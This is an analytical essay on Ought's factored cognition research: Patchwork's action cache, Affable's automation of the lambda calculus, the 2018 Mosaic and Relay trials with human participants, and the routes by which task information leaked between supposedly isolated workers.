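| What is the length of list `$1`? | `ask Is $1 empty?` |
| The same, with `$a1` locked | `unlock $a1` |
| `$a1` is "No" | `ask What is the remainder of list $1?` |
| A second sub-question, with `$a2` locked | `ask What is the length of list $a2?` |
| A third sub-question, with `$a3` locked | `ask What is 1 + $a3?` |
| A fourth sub-question, with `$a4` locked | `reply $a4` |
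| `$a1` is "Yes" | `reply 0` |

Each item in the list takes six actions and the empty end takes three, so a list of 100 items takes 603 actions without the cache. With the cache, people take only seven, six for a workspace with an item in it and one for the empty workspace. The empty workspace's first two actions are already cached because the two workspaces look identical until the worker opens `$a1`. At a minute per action, that is seven minutes of work instead of about ten hours. A longer list, or a list of completely different things, needs no further human actions at this level.

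The saving depends on how the program numbers its pointers. The first worker asks for the length of `$a2`, but the next worker has to see that list as `$1`, or her question will look new. Ought's example relies on this numbering, since both of its workspaces call their list #1. Ought's README doesn't specify how the scheduler compares contexts, but it must compare labels and ignore the addresses behind them for an action to carry over to a new list. Different lists have different addresses in the data store, so comparing addresses would find a match only when the same list came up again.

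Many tasks contain routines like this. In its talks, Ought gave the example of applying an operation to every item in a list. Workers check whether the list is empty, take the first item, apply the operation to it, and go on to the rest. If the operation is also behind a pointer, the same stored actions work for translating a list of sentences and estimating the cost of a list of projects. Ought expected memoization to be "a big win" if many contexts are this simple.

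### The sub-questions that still need people

The seven actions leave three other kinds of question to other workers. To answer "Is `$1` empty?", a worker opens `$1`. In the README's notation, every item has its own brackets, so she sees a non-empty list as two locked pointers, one to the first item and one to the rest, whatever the item is. Three stored actions are therefore enough to answer this question for every such list: opening `$1`, replying "No" to two pointers, and replying "Yes" to an empty message. Without brackets around the items, the worker would see the first item itself, and a human would have to write a new reply for every new item. Answering "What is the remainder of list `$1`?" takes two stored actions, opening `$1` and replying with the second pointer.

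Addition takes more human actions because the worker has to see the number. Opening the pointer in "What is 1 + `$1`?" is the same action every time, but it reveals a different number each time, from 0 to 99, so a person has to type the sum in 100 different contexts. Not counting the extra `unlock` needed when a reply is only a pointer, the whole job takes 1,205 actions without the cache and 113 with it, of which 101 are for addition. A second list of 100 items then needs no human work, and a list of 150 needs 50 more sums.

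Workers can also leave most of a number hidden behind a pointer. Ought mentioned in its talks that very large numbers would have to be nested pointers instead of plain text. Suppose a number is a linked list of digits, starting with the units. To add 1, a worker opens the number and then its first digit. If the digit is anything from 0 to 8, she replies with the next digit up and a pointer to the remaining digits, which she never reads. If it is 9, she asks someone to add 1 to the remaining digits and replies with a 0 followed by that answer. Fourteen stored actions are enough to add 1 to any number: one to open the number, one to open its first digit, one for each of the ten digits, one to reply after a carry, and one for when no digits are left. Each sum now has more steps, but the program performs them using the stored actions.

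Ought's README demonstrates automation with a related task, checking whether a list is sorted. A natural method is to compare each item with the next. The actions that walk down the list and pick out neighbours can be the same for every list, but a person has to look at two letters to compare them. For the README's sample list of a, b, c and d, that would mean judging three pairs. The alphabet has 676 ordered pairs of letters, so after enough lists people would have judged them all. Pairs of names or sentences have no such limit, unless workers compare them letter by letter.

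### Endless loops and visible budgets

A person who passes her question on unchanged wastes one action, but with a cache the program repeats that action in each new workspace, because the context is the same, and never returns to a person. Ought's explicit check against such loops can't stop the program every time a context reappears further down the tree, because the list-length method repeats a context 100 times. The check has to take account of the contents behind the labels, which change as the list gets shorter.

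Such a check would miss some loops. If a worker always responds to a question about a list by asking about the same list with one item added, the list grows forever and the same content never comes up twice. In a system that can run any algorithm, no check can catch every endless computation without also stopping some that would have finished. A budget that shrinks with every sub-question would stop all endless computations.

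Budgets would interfere with the cache, however. A worker's budget is part of her workspace, so two contexts that differ only in their budgets count as different. Suppose the worker at the top of the list example has a budget of 1,000 and each level below gets a little less. Then no two levels have the same context, and people have to take all 603 actions. The next list could reuse this work only where its budgets happened to match.

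Ought considered three remedies. First, the program could round each budget to the nearest power of 10, as Christiano had done in some of his own programs. Budgets between 1 and 1,000 would then appear as one of four numbers, and the list example would need at most 28 actions. But a worker who saw 100 wouldn't know whether she had 60 to hand out or 300. Second, the program could put the budget behind a pointer. Workers who needed it could ask for the nearest power of 10, and everyone else's contexts would match regardless of the budget. Third, the program could predict what the worker would do, treating sufficiently similar contexts as equivalent instead of looking for an exact match. This would help in many more situations, but the program would have to determine which differences matter.

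### Two examples that automated a whole language

Ought described Affable, the Haskell program that replaced Patchwork, as effectively an interpreter for a simple functional language, in which people supply the code as the program needs it. The cached actions form a program, which Affable can export as fairly readable Haskell.

Elkins wanted to verify that a finite number of human actions can automate any computation. He used the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which everything is a function but that can still express any computation. For example, λx.x is the function that returns its input unchanged. Elkins worked through the question "What does [expression] evaluate to?" for two expressions. The first, (λx.x)(λy.y), applies this function to a copy of itself and gives λy.y. The second, (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), applies a function that takes two inputs and returns the first, so it gives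 λw.w.

Elkins used the CEK machine, a known procedure for evaluating such expressions. It keeps track of the expression it is working on, the values of the variables so far, and what remains to be done. An expression can only be a variable, a function, or one expression applied to another, so the machine needs few kinds of step. It looks up a variable's value, for instance, and in an application it evaluates the function first and saves the input for later. The shorter example has only one variable to look up, while the longer one requires the machine to look past the newer variable *y* to find *x*. This is presumably one reason Elkins needed both examples.

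After these two examples, Affable could evaluate every later expression without help. It handled exponentiation with Church numerals, which represent a number *n* as a function that applies another function *n* times. It also ran expressions that never finish. Elkins read the exported code and confirmed that the stored actions were correct. For a small program, reading the code gives better evidence than a few more test cases, because the reader can see how the program handles each kind of step.

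The result greatly reduces the human time that Ought's universality argument requires. A million steps of a Turing machine took 25,000 hours when a person carried out each one. With a cache, people would act only a few times for each row of the machine's table, and the program would do the rest. But in the examples, Elkins carried out an algorithm that he already knew and that other people had invented, and Affable recorded it. Nobody has an algorithm like that for explaining why a character in a novel does something.

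Open-ended questions also produce fewer repeated contexts. In the earlier book example, 2,000 workers read a passage each and 1,999 merge two summaries. Suppose a worker with a passage opens it and replies, which takes two actions, while a worker who merges opens her part of the book, asks about each half, opens both answers and replies, which takes six. The whole tree takes 15,994 actions. The cache can automate nearly 10,000 of them, but only the trivial ones that come before any of the book's text is visible. People still have to read every passage and write every summary. They also have to open every second answer, because the text of the first is already on the screen and makes the context new. If someone asks another question about the same book, its wording changes every context and the work starts again, unless the question is behind a pointer.

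In its talks, Ought left open whether a good human policy would be small enough to work as a lookup table or would cover so many subjects that only sophisticated machine learning could imitate it. Affable's table for the lambda calculus is tiny, which settles the question for that domain but gives no evidence about novels.

### Workers who are not functions

Ought said in the same talks that it was pretending all humans are essentially identical, which it called "obviously false". This let it consider the simpler problem of learning a single policy. But in a cache, the differences between people matter in practice, because whoever reaches a context first decides what happens there from then on.

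Suppose workers make a mistake in 1% of their actions, and any mistake spoils the answer. If people take all 603 actions in the list example themselves, they have about a 0.2% chance of getting the right answer. If they take only seven and the cache reuses those for the rest, the chance is about 93%. The cache makes a correct answer more likely, but a stored mistake is worse than an ordinary one because later runs repeat it. For example, if the worker at the end of the first list types `reply 1` instead of `reply 0`, Patchwork will count one item too many in every list. Changing one entry would fix this, but none of Patchwork's four commands changes a stored action.

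A single person is not a pure function either, because she gets tired, thinks of better ways to split a question, and remembers earlier contexts. Someone who uses Patchwork alone might type in a list of three items and then reply "3" to "What is the length of list `$1`?" without unlocking `$1`. The program would then reuse that answer for every list, whatever its length. A choice made while a pointer is locked is safe to repeat only if the worker doesn't know what the pointer contains.

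Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that even skilled participants in Ought's later trials sometimes misread the question or the text and chose a wrong answer by accident. As a first step, Ought looked into giving the same subtask to several people and letting them vote. Patchwork's cache would prevent this, because it would reuse the first person's action instead of asking anyone else. A modified version could hold the vote before storing an action. With three people per context, the list example would take 21 actions instead of seven. If each person independently makes a mistake 1% of the time, two or more would be wrong in about 0.03% of contexts. Voting is harder when the action is a sub-question, because two sensible people rarely choose the same words, and it doesn't help if everyone shares a misconception.

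Repetition is also a disadvantage when the asker wants variety. If a worker asks for approaches to a problem and finds them all useless, asking again in the same context returns the same list, so she has to reword her question to get new ideas.

### From exact matches to whole subtrees

Rewording a question also bypasses the cache when nobody intends it to. "How long is list `$1`?" doesn't match anything stored under "What is the length of list `$1`?" In its taxonomy, Ought suggested using machine learning to recognise questions that mean the same thing and to decide when to hide values behind pointers. The more ambitious step was to imitate the worker in contexts that nobody had seen before. Such a program has to recognise when it can't make a good prediction and leave the choice to a person. Even a program that is right 99% of the time gets through 100 choices without a mistake only about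 37% of the time.

Ought had tried to study this problem in a separate project with researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. They asked people how likely various statements about politics and numerical estimates were to be true, and gave them more time to think with each round. The goal was to predict the slow judgments mostly from the fast ones. This was difficult, partly because of problems with the data. When two of the researchers tried to make the predictions by hand, they did about as well as a simple model. Ought reported that the project took about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time for relatively little scientific gain.

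By 2019 Ought had also trained GPT-2, an early language model, to split up questions such as how much all the world's beards weigh. The model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time, and it learned only when the data was in a rigid format. A step that differs from the human one can still be good, so 15% probably understates what the model could do. Ought called the results weak initial evidence that the approach might be promising.

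Even a much better imitator would not have been enough for the largest trees. Some methods Ought had in mind, such as considering every possible sub-phrase of a paragraph, take exponentially many actions. Ought pointed out in its talks that automating 90% of those actions would not make such a method practical. If a tree doubles at every level, level 30 has more than a billion workspaces, and automating 90% of them leaves over 100 million for people, which is equivalent to making the tree a little over three levels shorter.

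Ought concluded that it would need to automate entire subtrees. The cache does this in one sense, since people no longer have to work on a subtree once every context in it has a stored action. But the scheduler still has to take each step, so a tree that is too large for people soon becomes too large for the computer. Distillation, the training step in iterated amplification, avoids this by teaching a model to give the subtree's answer directly. The model would have to learn this without an exponential amount of data, a problem Ought left aside in its talks.

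## The 2018 trials with people, and Ought's conclusions

By July 2018, Ought had tried Mosaic only in informal sessions with one person, and thought it should already have run basic trials with several users. It also thought it might have built the web app too early, because it would have to rewrite large parts of it after settling the concepts in a program like Patchwork.

These criticisms are hard to act on together, because more conceptual work delays the first group trial, while an early trial has to use an app whose concepts are still unsettled. In July Ought leaned towards the conceptual work, perhaps by writing "throwaway" code to try out ideas. It planned to put off extensive trials until it had a web app that could reuse stored actions, because otherwise people would have to repeat the same routine steps for every list or passage. In the meantime, it planned to run a few small trials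 with the existing version of Mosaic.

Ought had to wait for an automatic scheduler before starting those trials, but by the time they began, it was no longer waiting for the cache. By the end of the year, Ought counted about 100 participant-hours, half with Mosaic and half with a new app called Relay.

### How Mosaic divided the work

Mosaic's scheduler chose which workspace each participant saw next. It kept two people from working on the same workspace at once, spread the work evenly across the top-level questions, and had people finish sub-questions before the parent questions.

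Spreading the work across several trees keeps people busy, because a single tree may not have enough open sub-questions for everyone. In a short session, it can also leave more trees unfinished. Suppose seven people have an hour to answer five questions that each take two person-hours. They would finish three if they took the questions one at a time and always had enough to do, but none if they divided their time evenly, because each question would get only 84 minutes. Since people answer sub-questions first, an unfinished tree usually has no answer at the top, even if many of its sub-questions have answers.

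Each workspace had a time budget, which a participant could use by working there or pass on to sub-questions. For example, if a question started with 15 minutes, the first person might spend 90 seconds on it and give four minutes to each of three sub-questions, leaving 90 seconds to combine the answers.

Time budgets push people to divide their work because nobody can do much in 90 seconds. Mosaic's bandwidth limit serves the same purpose by restricting characters instead of time.

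Ought also added a new role for people, the oracle. An oracle has an unlimited budget, knows the full background of the task, and directly answers the sub-questions that would provide the least evidence about whether decomposition works. The other participants answer the rest. Suppose the task is to say why an author mentions a harbour. Workers could obviously find the paragraph that mentions the harbour by checking the paragraphs one at a time, so an oracle can just name it. What the author thinks of the harbour is harder to break into smaller questions, so Ought would learn more by leaving that question to the other participants.

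If a sub-question would otherwise take 20 workspaces at 90 seconds each, an oracle saves the other participants half an hour. But someone has to decide in advance which sub-questions are easy to split, and if they are wrong, the trial misses a difficulty it was meant to expose. A correct answer from a tree with oracles is evidence for decomposition only if ordinary workers could also have answered the oracles' sub-questions.

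### Seven one-hour sessions

In the last two months of 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions online, about one a week. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the AI safety institute MIRI and similar organisations. They contributed about 50 hours, including time spent discussing strategies and giving feedback. Even if they had spent all that time in workspaces, at 90 seconds each they would have completed 2,000, half the number the earlier book example needs to answer one question about one novel.

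In all but one session, participants worked on reading questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Each question at that time had four answer choices and referred to a passage of roughly 500 to 750 words. Every session except the last had a time limit, usually 90 seconds per workspace. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would get through 375 words in that time, so she couldn't finish even a short passage.

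Ought described the second session in more detail. Participants worked on five questions, which produced five trees, and each person saw one workspace at a time. They also discussed strategy and problems in a chat during the session, so the workspaces were not their only source of information. Ought summarised each session's feedback in a document and kept a running list of strategies for splitting questions.

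The participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought attributed this to the extra time needed to split up the work. A question that took one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours with factored cognition, or about 12 times as long. Ought did not say whether it meant hours of work or elapsed time, but an hour was too short either way. In the second session, participants did 7 to 10 hours of work on five questions, including discussion, which is an average of at most two hours each. The low number of solved questions is therefore weak evidence that the questions were unsuited to decomposition. Ought thought that its participants could have solved many or all of them with more time.

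Some of this overhead would arise even if everyone knew what to do. If workers cut a 750-word passage into pieces of 300 characters, as in the book example, they need 15 workspaces to read the pieces and 14 to merge the summaries. At 90 seconds each, that comes to about 44 minutes. Ought's participants also had to work out a procedure and then choose between four answers that may all have sounded plausible.

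The factor of 12 in the autumn figures combines the time added by splitting a question with the time added by keeping people apart. The figures therefore do not show how much harder true isolation makes decomposition, which Ought had hoped to learn from group trials. The 5 to 10 minutes is how long one person takes to read the passage normally, without splitting the question. One person building the whole tree in Mosaic would also be slow, because she would have to write down every sub-question and answer. To separate the two effects, Ought would have needed a second group of people who each built whole trees alone.

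Ought learned a good deal about how to run sessions. It wanted mostly the same people to return each week so that they could get better at splitting questions and improve their strategies, though returning participants also bring knowledge they didn't get from any workspace. Nearly all of Mosaic's improvements came from participants' suggestions, and many more suggestions had yet to be implemented.

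Participants also needed shared norms, such as what to do with spare time. Someone given four minutes who finds an answer in one could spend the other three checking it or return them for use elsewhere in the tree. Either habit can work, but if people differ, someone who receives a quick answer can't tell whether anybody has checked it. Participants proposed norms, but by the end of the year they did not yet consistently agree on or follow them.

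### The dropped rule about pointers

In its early internal trials, Ought asked participants not to use all their available time or expand too many pointers ("unlock" them, in Patchwork's terms). Ought later dropped these requirements to make taking part simpler. In the "no holds barred" version, participants could answer the top question by any means Mosaic allowed.

The old rule against opening "too many" pointers helped keep views small, since a worker's view grows with each pointer she opens. But the rule was hard to follow, because "too many" is vague and someone who wants to get the answer right always has a reason to open one more. If a tree failed, Ought couldn't easily tell whether the question was hard to split or a participant had been too cautious. A limit in the software applies equally to everyone and lets people try as hard as they can within it.

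Once the rule was gone, time was the main limit in most sessions. With the passage behind pointers, a participant could have opened and read half to three-quarters of it in 90 seconds. That amount of text would be a tiny part of a novel, but it contains most of the information relevant to an SAT question. These sessions therefore provide little evidence about how people manage when each sees only a small fraction of the material.

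Ought found that the time limit forced people to divide up the work but also made them frantic, which might have made the problems harder than necessary. By December Ought was more optimistic about limiting bandwidth, for example to 400 characters of input and output per workspace. It did not report a comparison of the two limits on the same questions.

With this change, a worker would see far less text than she could read in 90 seconds, since 400 characters take about 16 seconds at the reading speed above, but she could think about it for as long as she liked. This fits Ought's original reason for isolating workers reasonably well, because the record would still contain what she knew about the task. It would contain less of the reasoning that led to her answer, since she could do a lot of it without writing it down.

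Pointers would also matter more under a strict character limit. With only a time limit, a participant can paste a 600-word SAT passage into a sub-question as plain text. A 400-character limit would rule that out, just as it would for a whole book, and the question and its four possible answers might already take up 300 characters. The participant would have to put the passage, and probably most of the answers, behind pointers, then ask other people about one answer or one paragraph at a time.

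### Relay and its 281 attempts

Relay let Ought see what people do without the tree of questions that Mosaic enforces. The AI researcher Buck Shlegeris had the original idea. Ben Goldhaber built the app and ran the trials from September to November 2018. He and Owain Evans, a member of Ought's board, described the trials in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020).

The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a short program. One simple problem asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the problem, a shared Google document for notes, and a code editor. After ten minutes she had to leave, and the next player took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when someone reached the correct answer, which the website could check automatically.

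Ought counted 98 players, who made 281 attempts on 40 problems in about 47 hours. (Goldhaber and Evans give 103 programmers and 48 hours.) The players solved four of the problems, but they had little time for most of the 40. The average problem got seven turns, or 70 minutes, and 15 got fewer than five turns. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone, so many of the relays stopped before a single person would have finished. The two also expected a relay to be substantially slower than one person.

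In one relay, three successive players solved a problem called Prize Strings, each building quickly on what the others had left. On A Scoop of Blancmange, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by only 0.00000001, so the problem did not count as solved. The longest relay had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours on Pandigital Step Numbers. Their program recorded which digits a number contained, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as missing, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished.

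Anyone in that relay who reached the code after the mistake could see the faulty line, but the program was so large and complicated that the mistake was hard to find in ten minutes. In the earlier Sydney example, a locked pointer hid the mistake. Showing workers more of the task doesn't help much if they have no time to examine it. The players who left tests for parts of a problem gave later players a way to find mistakes without reading all the code.

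One player commented on the post that he sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step, and that reading the problem and the earlier attempts could use up all ten minutes. He made the most progress when somebody had left a specific task. In one problem about prime numbers, for example, the players needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and he could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Nobody had required the players to create self-contained sub-tasks, but this one worked much like a Mosaic sub-question. This is only one player's recollection, but it is encouraging for Ought's approach.

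The players also developed ways to help others skip material. They labelled their notes with square brackets and crossed out parts that later players could ignore. They restated problems more simply, kept lists of tasks, and marked which ones were ready to do. Some players spent entire turns tidying the document. Pointers might have helped here, since a player could have left a page of short labels and hidden the details behind them, but this is a guess because Relay had no pointers.

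Ought identified several reasons why the results were hard to interpret. People often needed several attempts to learn that they should make the next player's work easier instead of making as much progress as possible themselves, and many played too few turns to learn this. Some could not have solved the problems alone, so a relay might have failed for reasons unrelated to the ten-minute turns. Players who didn't know each other had no good reason to trust the code they inherited, and some of it contained bugs. Ought responded by moving to small teams.

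### Why the two sets of trials cannot be ranked

The Mosaic and Relay trials each took about 50 hours of people's time but differed in almost every other way, so their results are hard to compare.

| | Mosaic | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7 to 10 per session, from AI research organisations | About 100 programmers in total, most with only a few turns |
| Task | Mostly SAT reading questions | Mathematical programming puzzles |
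| Usual time limit | 90 seconds per workspace | 10 minutes per turn |
| What a person saw | One workspace of a tree | The original problem, with all notes and code |
| One person's time alone | 5 to 10 minutes | 20 to 90 minutes |
| Result | "A few" questions solved | 4 of 40 problems solved |

A better result for either app would not show which of their many differences mattered. If Relay had solved half of its problems, for example, that could have meant that ten-minute turns work better than 90-second ones, that code is easier to hand over than an interpretation of a passage, or that people need to see the whole problem. A fair comparison would give the same problems to similar people in both apps, with the same total time.

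Goldhaber and Evans wrote that inexperienced players were "probably" less efficient in a relay than one person working alone. They said "probably" because they had not rigorously compared the two, and they thought players might improve with practice. In the comments, Goldhaber said that Ought might have gone on to competitions between teams if the groups had found the problems easy. The groups did not find them easy, and he couldn't tell whether the cause was the problems, the teams or the software. He saw little to conclude about factored cognition, but said that watching the players had given him many intuitions about designing software for this kind of work.

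### How much Ought concluded

Ought was similarly hesitant to draw conclusions about factored cognition from the Mosaic sessions, but wrote that if it had to, the approach seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that its participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with somewhat more practice and more time per question. It also thought the sessions had probably not reached the core difficulty of the problem.

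The word "surprisingly" makes the verdict hard to use, because it depends on what Ought had expected, and Ought had not published a prediction for these sessions. The verdict does rule out that participants were helpless once the app divided up their work, or that they solved everything in the first few weeks. Most people who had thought about it beforehand would probably have predicted something in between, so the result should not change their minds much.

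Ought was more confident about the SAT questions than its results justified. Its participants had finished only a few, and it did not report how many, or how accurate the answers were in the completed trees. Accuracy matters because each question has four options, so a group that guesses on five questions gets at least one right about 76% of the time. Still, Ought had watched people improve from week to week and could read the trees they produced, which is better evidence than the number of correct answers alone. Its forecast may well have been right, but it would have needed a longer trial to confirm it.

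Success on these questions would also have been a modest achievement, because the participants could already answer them alone in a few minutes. The trials tested whether a group keeps an ability when its members see only parts of the task, while Ought ultimately wanted groups to solve problems that no member could solve. In a comment on his spring talk, Stuhlmüller admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in his examples, which split ordinary problems directly. To go far beyond what they can do alone, he said, workers would have to specify general algorithms for learning and reasoning with concepts, which seemed harder to him. For example, someone reading an SAT passage relies on an understanding of English that she never has to explain. Ought planned to move towards finer decompositions that look more like such algorithms, since it would eventually need them as training data.

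Ought described all its trials up to that point as exploratory. They were meant to improve the apps, the strategies and the choice of questions, and to build intuition, not to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. Ought expected its trials to remain exploratory for at least a few more months. This was a reasonable way to start, since a large trial with a bad scheduler or the wrong questions would have wasted a lot of people's time. But the trials had no control group, and none compared workspaces with pointers to workspaces with plain text, so they could not show how much pointers helped or hindered the participants.

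Stuhlmüller later wrote that the trials also changed a lot from week to week, because their purpose was to get good feedback on the set-up from people who knew the research. He thought it would have been a mistake to stop at any point and run the current version on a larger scale, since it is easy to do busywork that reveals nothing about the real question. The seven sessions were therefore more like drafts of an experiment than repeated runs of it, so combining their results would not make the evidence much stronger.

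For 2019, Ought planned to run more trials with groups, use questions from a wider range of subjects, and gradually increase the number of participants. It also wanted to hire someone whose main job would be to run experiments. The biggest change was that Ought stopped asking groups to work out answers and had them judge other people's arguments instead. A reader commented under *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, a post about one of these later trials, that the results did not seem very conclusive, and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had mentioned.

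## How information still passed between workers

In the design that Ought presented in its spring talks, workers are meant to communicate through the question, the answers to sub-questions and the notes in the scratchpad. A leak is task information that reaches a worker some other way, such as through a colleague's remark or the worker's own memory of an earlier workspace.

Ought isolated workers to keep the record of each step complete and to find out whether people can solve a problem when none of them has the big picture. A long note about the main question leaves the record complete but gives its reader the big picture. A one-word hint in a chat reveals very little of the task, but the record then lacks the word that decided the reader's answer. Stuhlmüller later defended steps that don't share the larger context, partly because they help ensure that the written reasoning is complete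 and that the conclusion really comes from it.

Ought's progress updates show that some routes for information to pass between workers existed in the Mosaic sessions, but they don't report how often information leaked. Patchwork's README shows that the program allowed other routes. The remaining routes are inferred from how people and programs worked.

| Route | Basis | Is it in the record? |
|---|---|---|
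| Clues in a question's wording | Both programs permitted them; what readers guessed is an inference | The words are, the guess isn't |
| Extra facts in answers and notes | Patchwork permitted them | Yes |
| Edits to a shared tree | Ought reported that Mosaic had editing; the effect on other workers is an inference | Only if the program keeps old versions |
| Links to earlier and finished workspaces | Patchwork permitted them | Partly |
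| Memory of other workspaces | Ought reported it for solo trials and one tree in 2019; for the 2018 sessions it is an inference | No |
| Chat and strategy documents | Ought reported both; leaks of task content are an inference | Not in the workspace |
| An oracle's background knowledge | Ought reported that oracles had it; leaks are an inference | The answer is, its basis isn't |
| Outside knowledge in a stored action | Patchwork permitted it | No |

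### What the wording of a question gives away

A worker who asks a sub-question usually knows more than the person who receives it, because she has seen the parent question and perhaps some answers. What she knows influences how she words the sub-question.

Suppose the main question about a novel is "Why does Margaret sell her house?" A worker suspects money trouble from earlier answers, so she asks, "Before the sale of the house, did Margaret owe anybody money in #1?" Here, #1 is a locked pointer to a chapter.

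The recipient hasn't opened #1, but she can already tell that Margaret owned a house and sold it. The asker takes the sale for granted, so she must want to know something else about it. Debts from before the sale would matter mainly as a reason for selling. So the main question is probably why Margaret sold her house, and the asker seems to think Margaret needed the money.

The recipient has now guessed both the main question and its likely answer before reading any of the book, so she could reply "Yes" without opening the chapter. The asker would take this as evidence from the text, although the recipient would only be repeating the asker's own suspicion. A more careful recipient would open the chapter, but the wording would still influence what she looks for. If a neighbour threatens Margaret in the same chapter, the recipient might not mention it because she is looking for a debt.

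The asker could reveal less by asking a broader question. "What do we learn about Margaret's finances in #1?" leaves out the sale. "List everything that happens to #2 in #1", with Margaret's name behind #2, also hides the interest in money, though the recipient has to open #2 to know whom to look for. Broader questions tend to need longer answers. If 20 things happen to Margaret in the chapter and each takes 60 characters to describe, the list has 1,200 characters, three times the 400-character limit that Ought suggested for a workspace. Somebody then has to search the list for the one event that matters.

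A character limit alone doesn't prevent the problem, since the revealing question has fewer than 70 characters. Meta-execution, which hides even the worker's own question behind pointers, would do much more to prevent it. Ought also thought meta-execution might help when reading something in full would make a worker malfunction, because the group could analyse it piece by piece. But each ordinary action would need its own tree of workspaces.

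Clues in the wording do little harm to the record, because a machine trained on the record gets the same words and can learn to make the same guess. Ought even encouraged some guessing by telling workers to return whatever is most helpful to the person who asked, which requires them to consider why that person wants to know. The main risk is that a worker may pick up the asker's own guess from her wording and repeat it, and she may then mistake the answer for independent evidence.

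Researchers can measure part of this effect by showing people a question with every pointer locked. Ought (2020) included a similar check in a later experiment on film reviews. Participants saw a claim about a review, without any quotes or arguments, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike. When forced to choose between true and false, participants judged 20 of 51 claims correctly, which is consistent with guessing. The claim writers had therefore avoided wording that revealed whether a claim was true.

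But the participants in that check could see the main claim, so the result doesn't show whether workers can reconstruct a main question that the program hides from them. To test that, researchers could show people the sub-question about Margaret's debts and four possible main questions. If people pick the right one much more than 25% of the time, the sub-question's wording reveals the main question.

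Mosaic's time budgets may have given workers a weaker clue. A worker who gets four minutes when most people get 90 seconds can guess that the asker considers the question difficult or important. Ought considered rounding budgets or hiding them behind pointers to make them compatible with the cache. Either change would also weaken this clue, but would make it harder for workers to plan.

### Answers, notes and edits

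The design lets a worker put more into an answer than the asker requested. A worker asked whether Margaret has debts might reply, "No, but her neighbour has threatened her," which passes on a fact that the question would have missed. The worker could also write, "No, and the other chapters aren't worth reading," and the asker can't easily tell whether that is good advice. Limiting replies to "yes", "no" and "unclear" would prevent workers from steering the asker in this way, but it would also exclude the neighbour's threat.

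Notes can pass on a conclusion without the reasons for it. If the scratchpad contains only "It's probably the debts", the next worker has to trust the note or start again. In its taxonomy, Ought required only that people be able to write and read the notes between successive workers in the time available. Over many turns, such notes can give a newcomer much of the understanding that one person would have gained by working on the question for days. The record can still be complete, because this understanding is written down, but the notes make the big picture easier to see. Limiting their length would force workers to discard some of that understanding.

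Edits can also carry information between branches of the tree. Suppose the worker at the top asks one person about Margaret's money and another about the events of chapter 9. The first answer mentions a debt, so the top worker changes the second question to "Does anyone ask Margaret for money in chapter 9?" Whoever opens that workspace next learns something from the other branch. They may also find notes from someone who was answering the original question.

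In the record, the old notes no longer fit the question above them. Patchwork's fixed contexts avoid this, but a corrected question has to be asked again. Mosaic could have kept its editing and saved a copy of the workspace before every action, but anyone learning from the record would then have had many more versions to go through.

### Links to other workspaces, and the case for reflection

In Patchwork, a three-word answer may come with a link to pages of notes. Links can also connect separate branches of the tree. If a worker includes `$w1` in a second sub-question, the recipient can read how another worker answered the first.

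Replacing a misleading note doesn't reliably hide it either, because the next worker can follow the predecessor link and read the old version.

Ought wanted reflection because some errors can't be seen from inside any one workspace. Suppose the question is how much a house renovation will cost. One worker estimates £15,000 for the kitchen, another estimates £9,000 for the bathroom, and the worker above them adds these up to £24,000. Both estimates include £3,000 for the same boiler, so the right total is £21,000. Neither estimate is wrong on its own, and the addition is correct. Somebody has to look at both workspaces to notice that the boiler was counted twice.

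But the worker who looks into both workspaces is no longer isolated from the reasoning in them. If she also reads everything below them, she may get a fairly complete picture of the renovation. Links also undermine character limits. In a program with both features, limiting a reply to 400 characters would achieve little if the reply linked to 4,000 characters of notes. If several workers are meant to check an answer independently, letting them read the original reasoning makes them more likely to repeat its mistakes.

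Patchwork's workspaces don't show which pointers a worker opened, so someone inspecting the kitchen estimate can't tell whether its author had also read the bathroom estimate. A visible history would solve this but give the next inspector more to read.

In a narrower kind of reflection, the worker would ask a question about the record without reading it herself. She could ask, "Do `$w1` and `$w2` count anything twice?" and get back "Yes, the boiler." She would still see little of the record, but other people would have to do the work of reading it. If both estimates have 20 items, one person can compare the two lists in a single workspace. If no worker may see more than one item from each list, they need 400 comparisons, which take ten hours at 90 seconds each.

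Ought had recognised a circular problem that arises here when the record is large. The group might need reflection before it could do such checks in small pieces.

Another option is to let someone outside the tree inspect it. Stuhlmüller later described developer tools that record each sub-step of a computation, so that Ought's staff could find errors by looking at the inputs and outputs. Workers can then stay isolated while the inspector sees everything. This works well for debugging a small tree, but is less helpful when the tree is too large for anyone to read, which is where Ought expected to need reflection most.

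How much of a problem reflection is therefore depends on why the workers are isolated. If the program records every workspace a worker opens, her decisions can still serve as training examples. But they are weaker evidence that people can solve problems without seeing the big picture, because some of the workers have seen it.

### One person in several workspaces

In the single-user trials, the same person wrote the sub-questions and answered them. She knew the main question throughout, and when an answer was ambiguous she could remember what she had meant by it. Ought therefore wanted a trial with "true isolation". The spring talks proposed giving every workspace to a different person, which would prevent information from passing between workspaces through one person's memory.

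Mosaic's group sessions only partly stopped information from passing between workers. None of the three rules Ought listed for the automatic scheduler kept a person away from workspaces related to one she had already seen. The rule that people finish sub-questions first may even have made such visits more likely, because a parent question becomes ready when someone finishes its last sub-question, which is also when that person needs a new task.

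Participants probably returned to the same tree often. If they spent half of a one-hour session in workspaces, at 90 seconds each, they had about 20 turns, or four for each of five trees. Someone who reads 250 words a minute could read half of a 750-word SAT passage in one turn and the other half in her next turn on that tree. She would then know the whole passage, although she had seen only half of it in each workspace. Ought did not report whether anyone did this, but the rules it described would have allowed it.

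Participants certainly returned to one later tree. It ran for more than two months without finishing, and Ought reported that 22 people worked on 195 assignments in it, an average of almost nine each. They had probably forgotten some details by the time they came back, but they could still recognise the subject.

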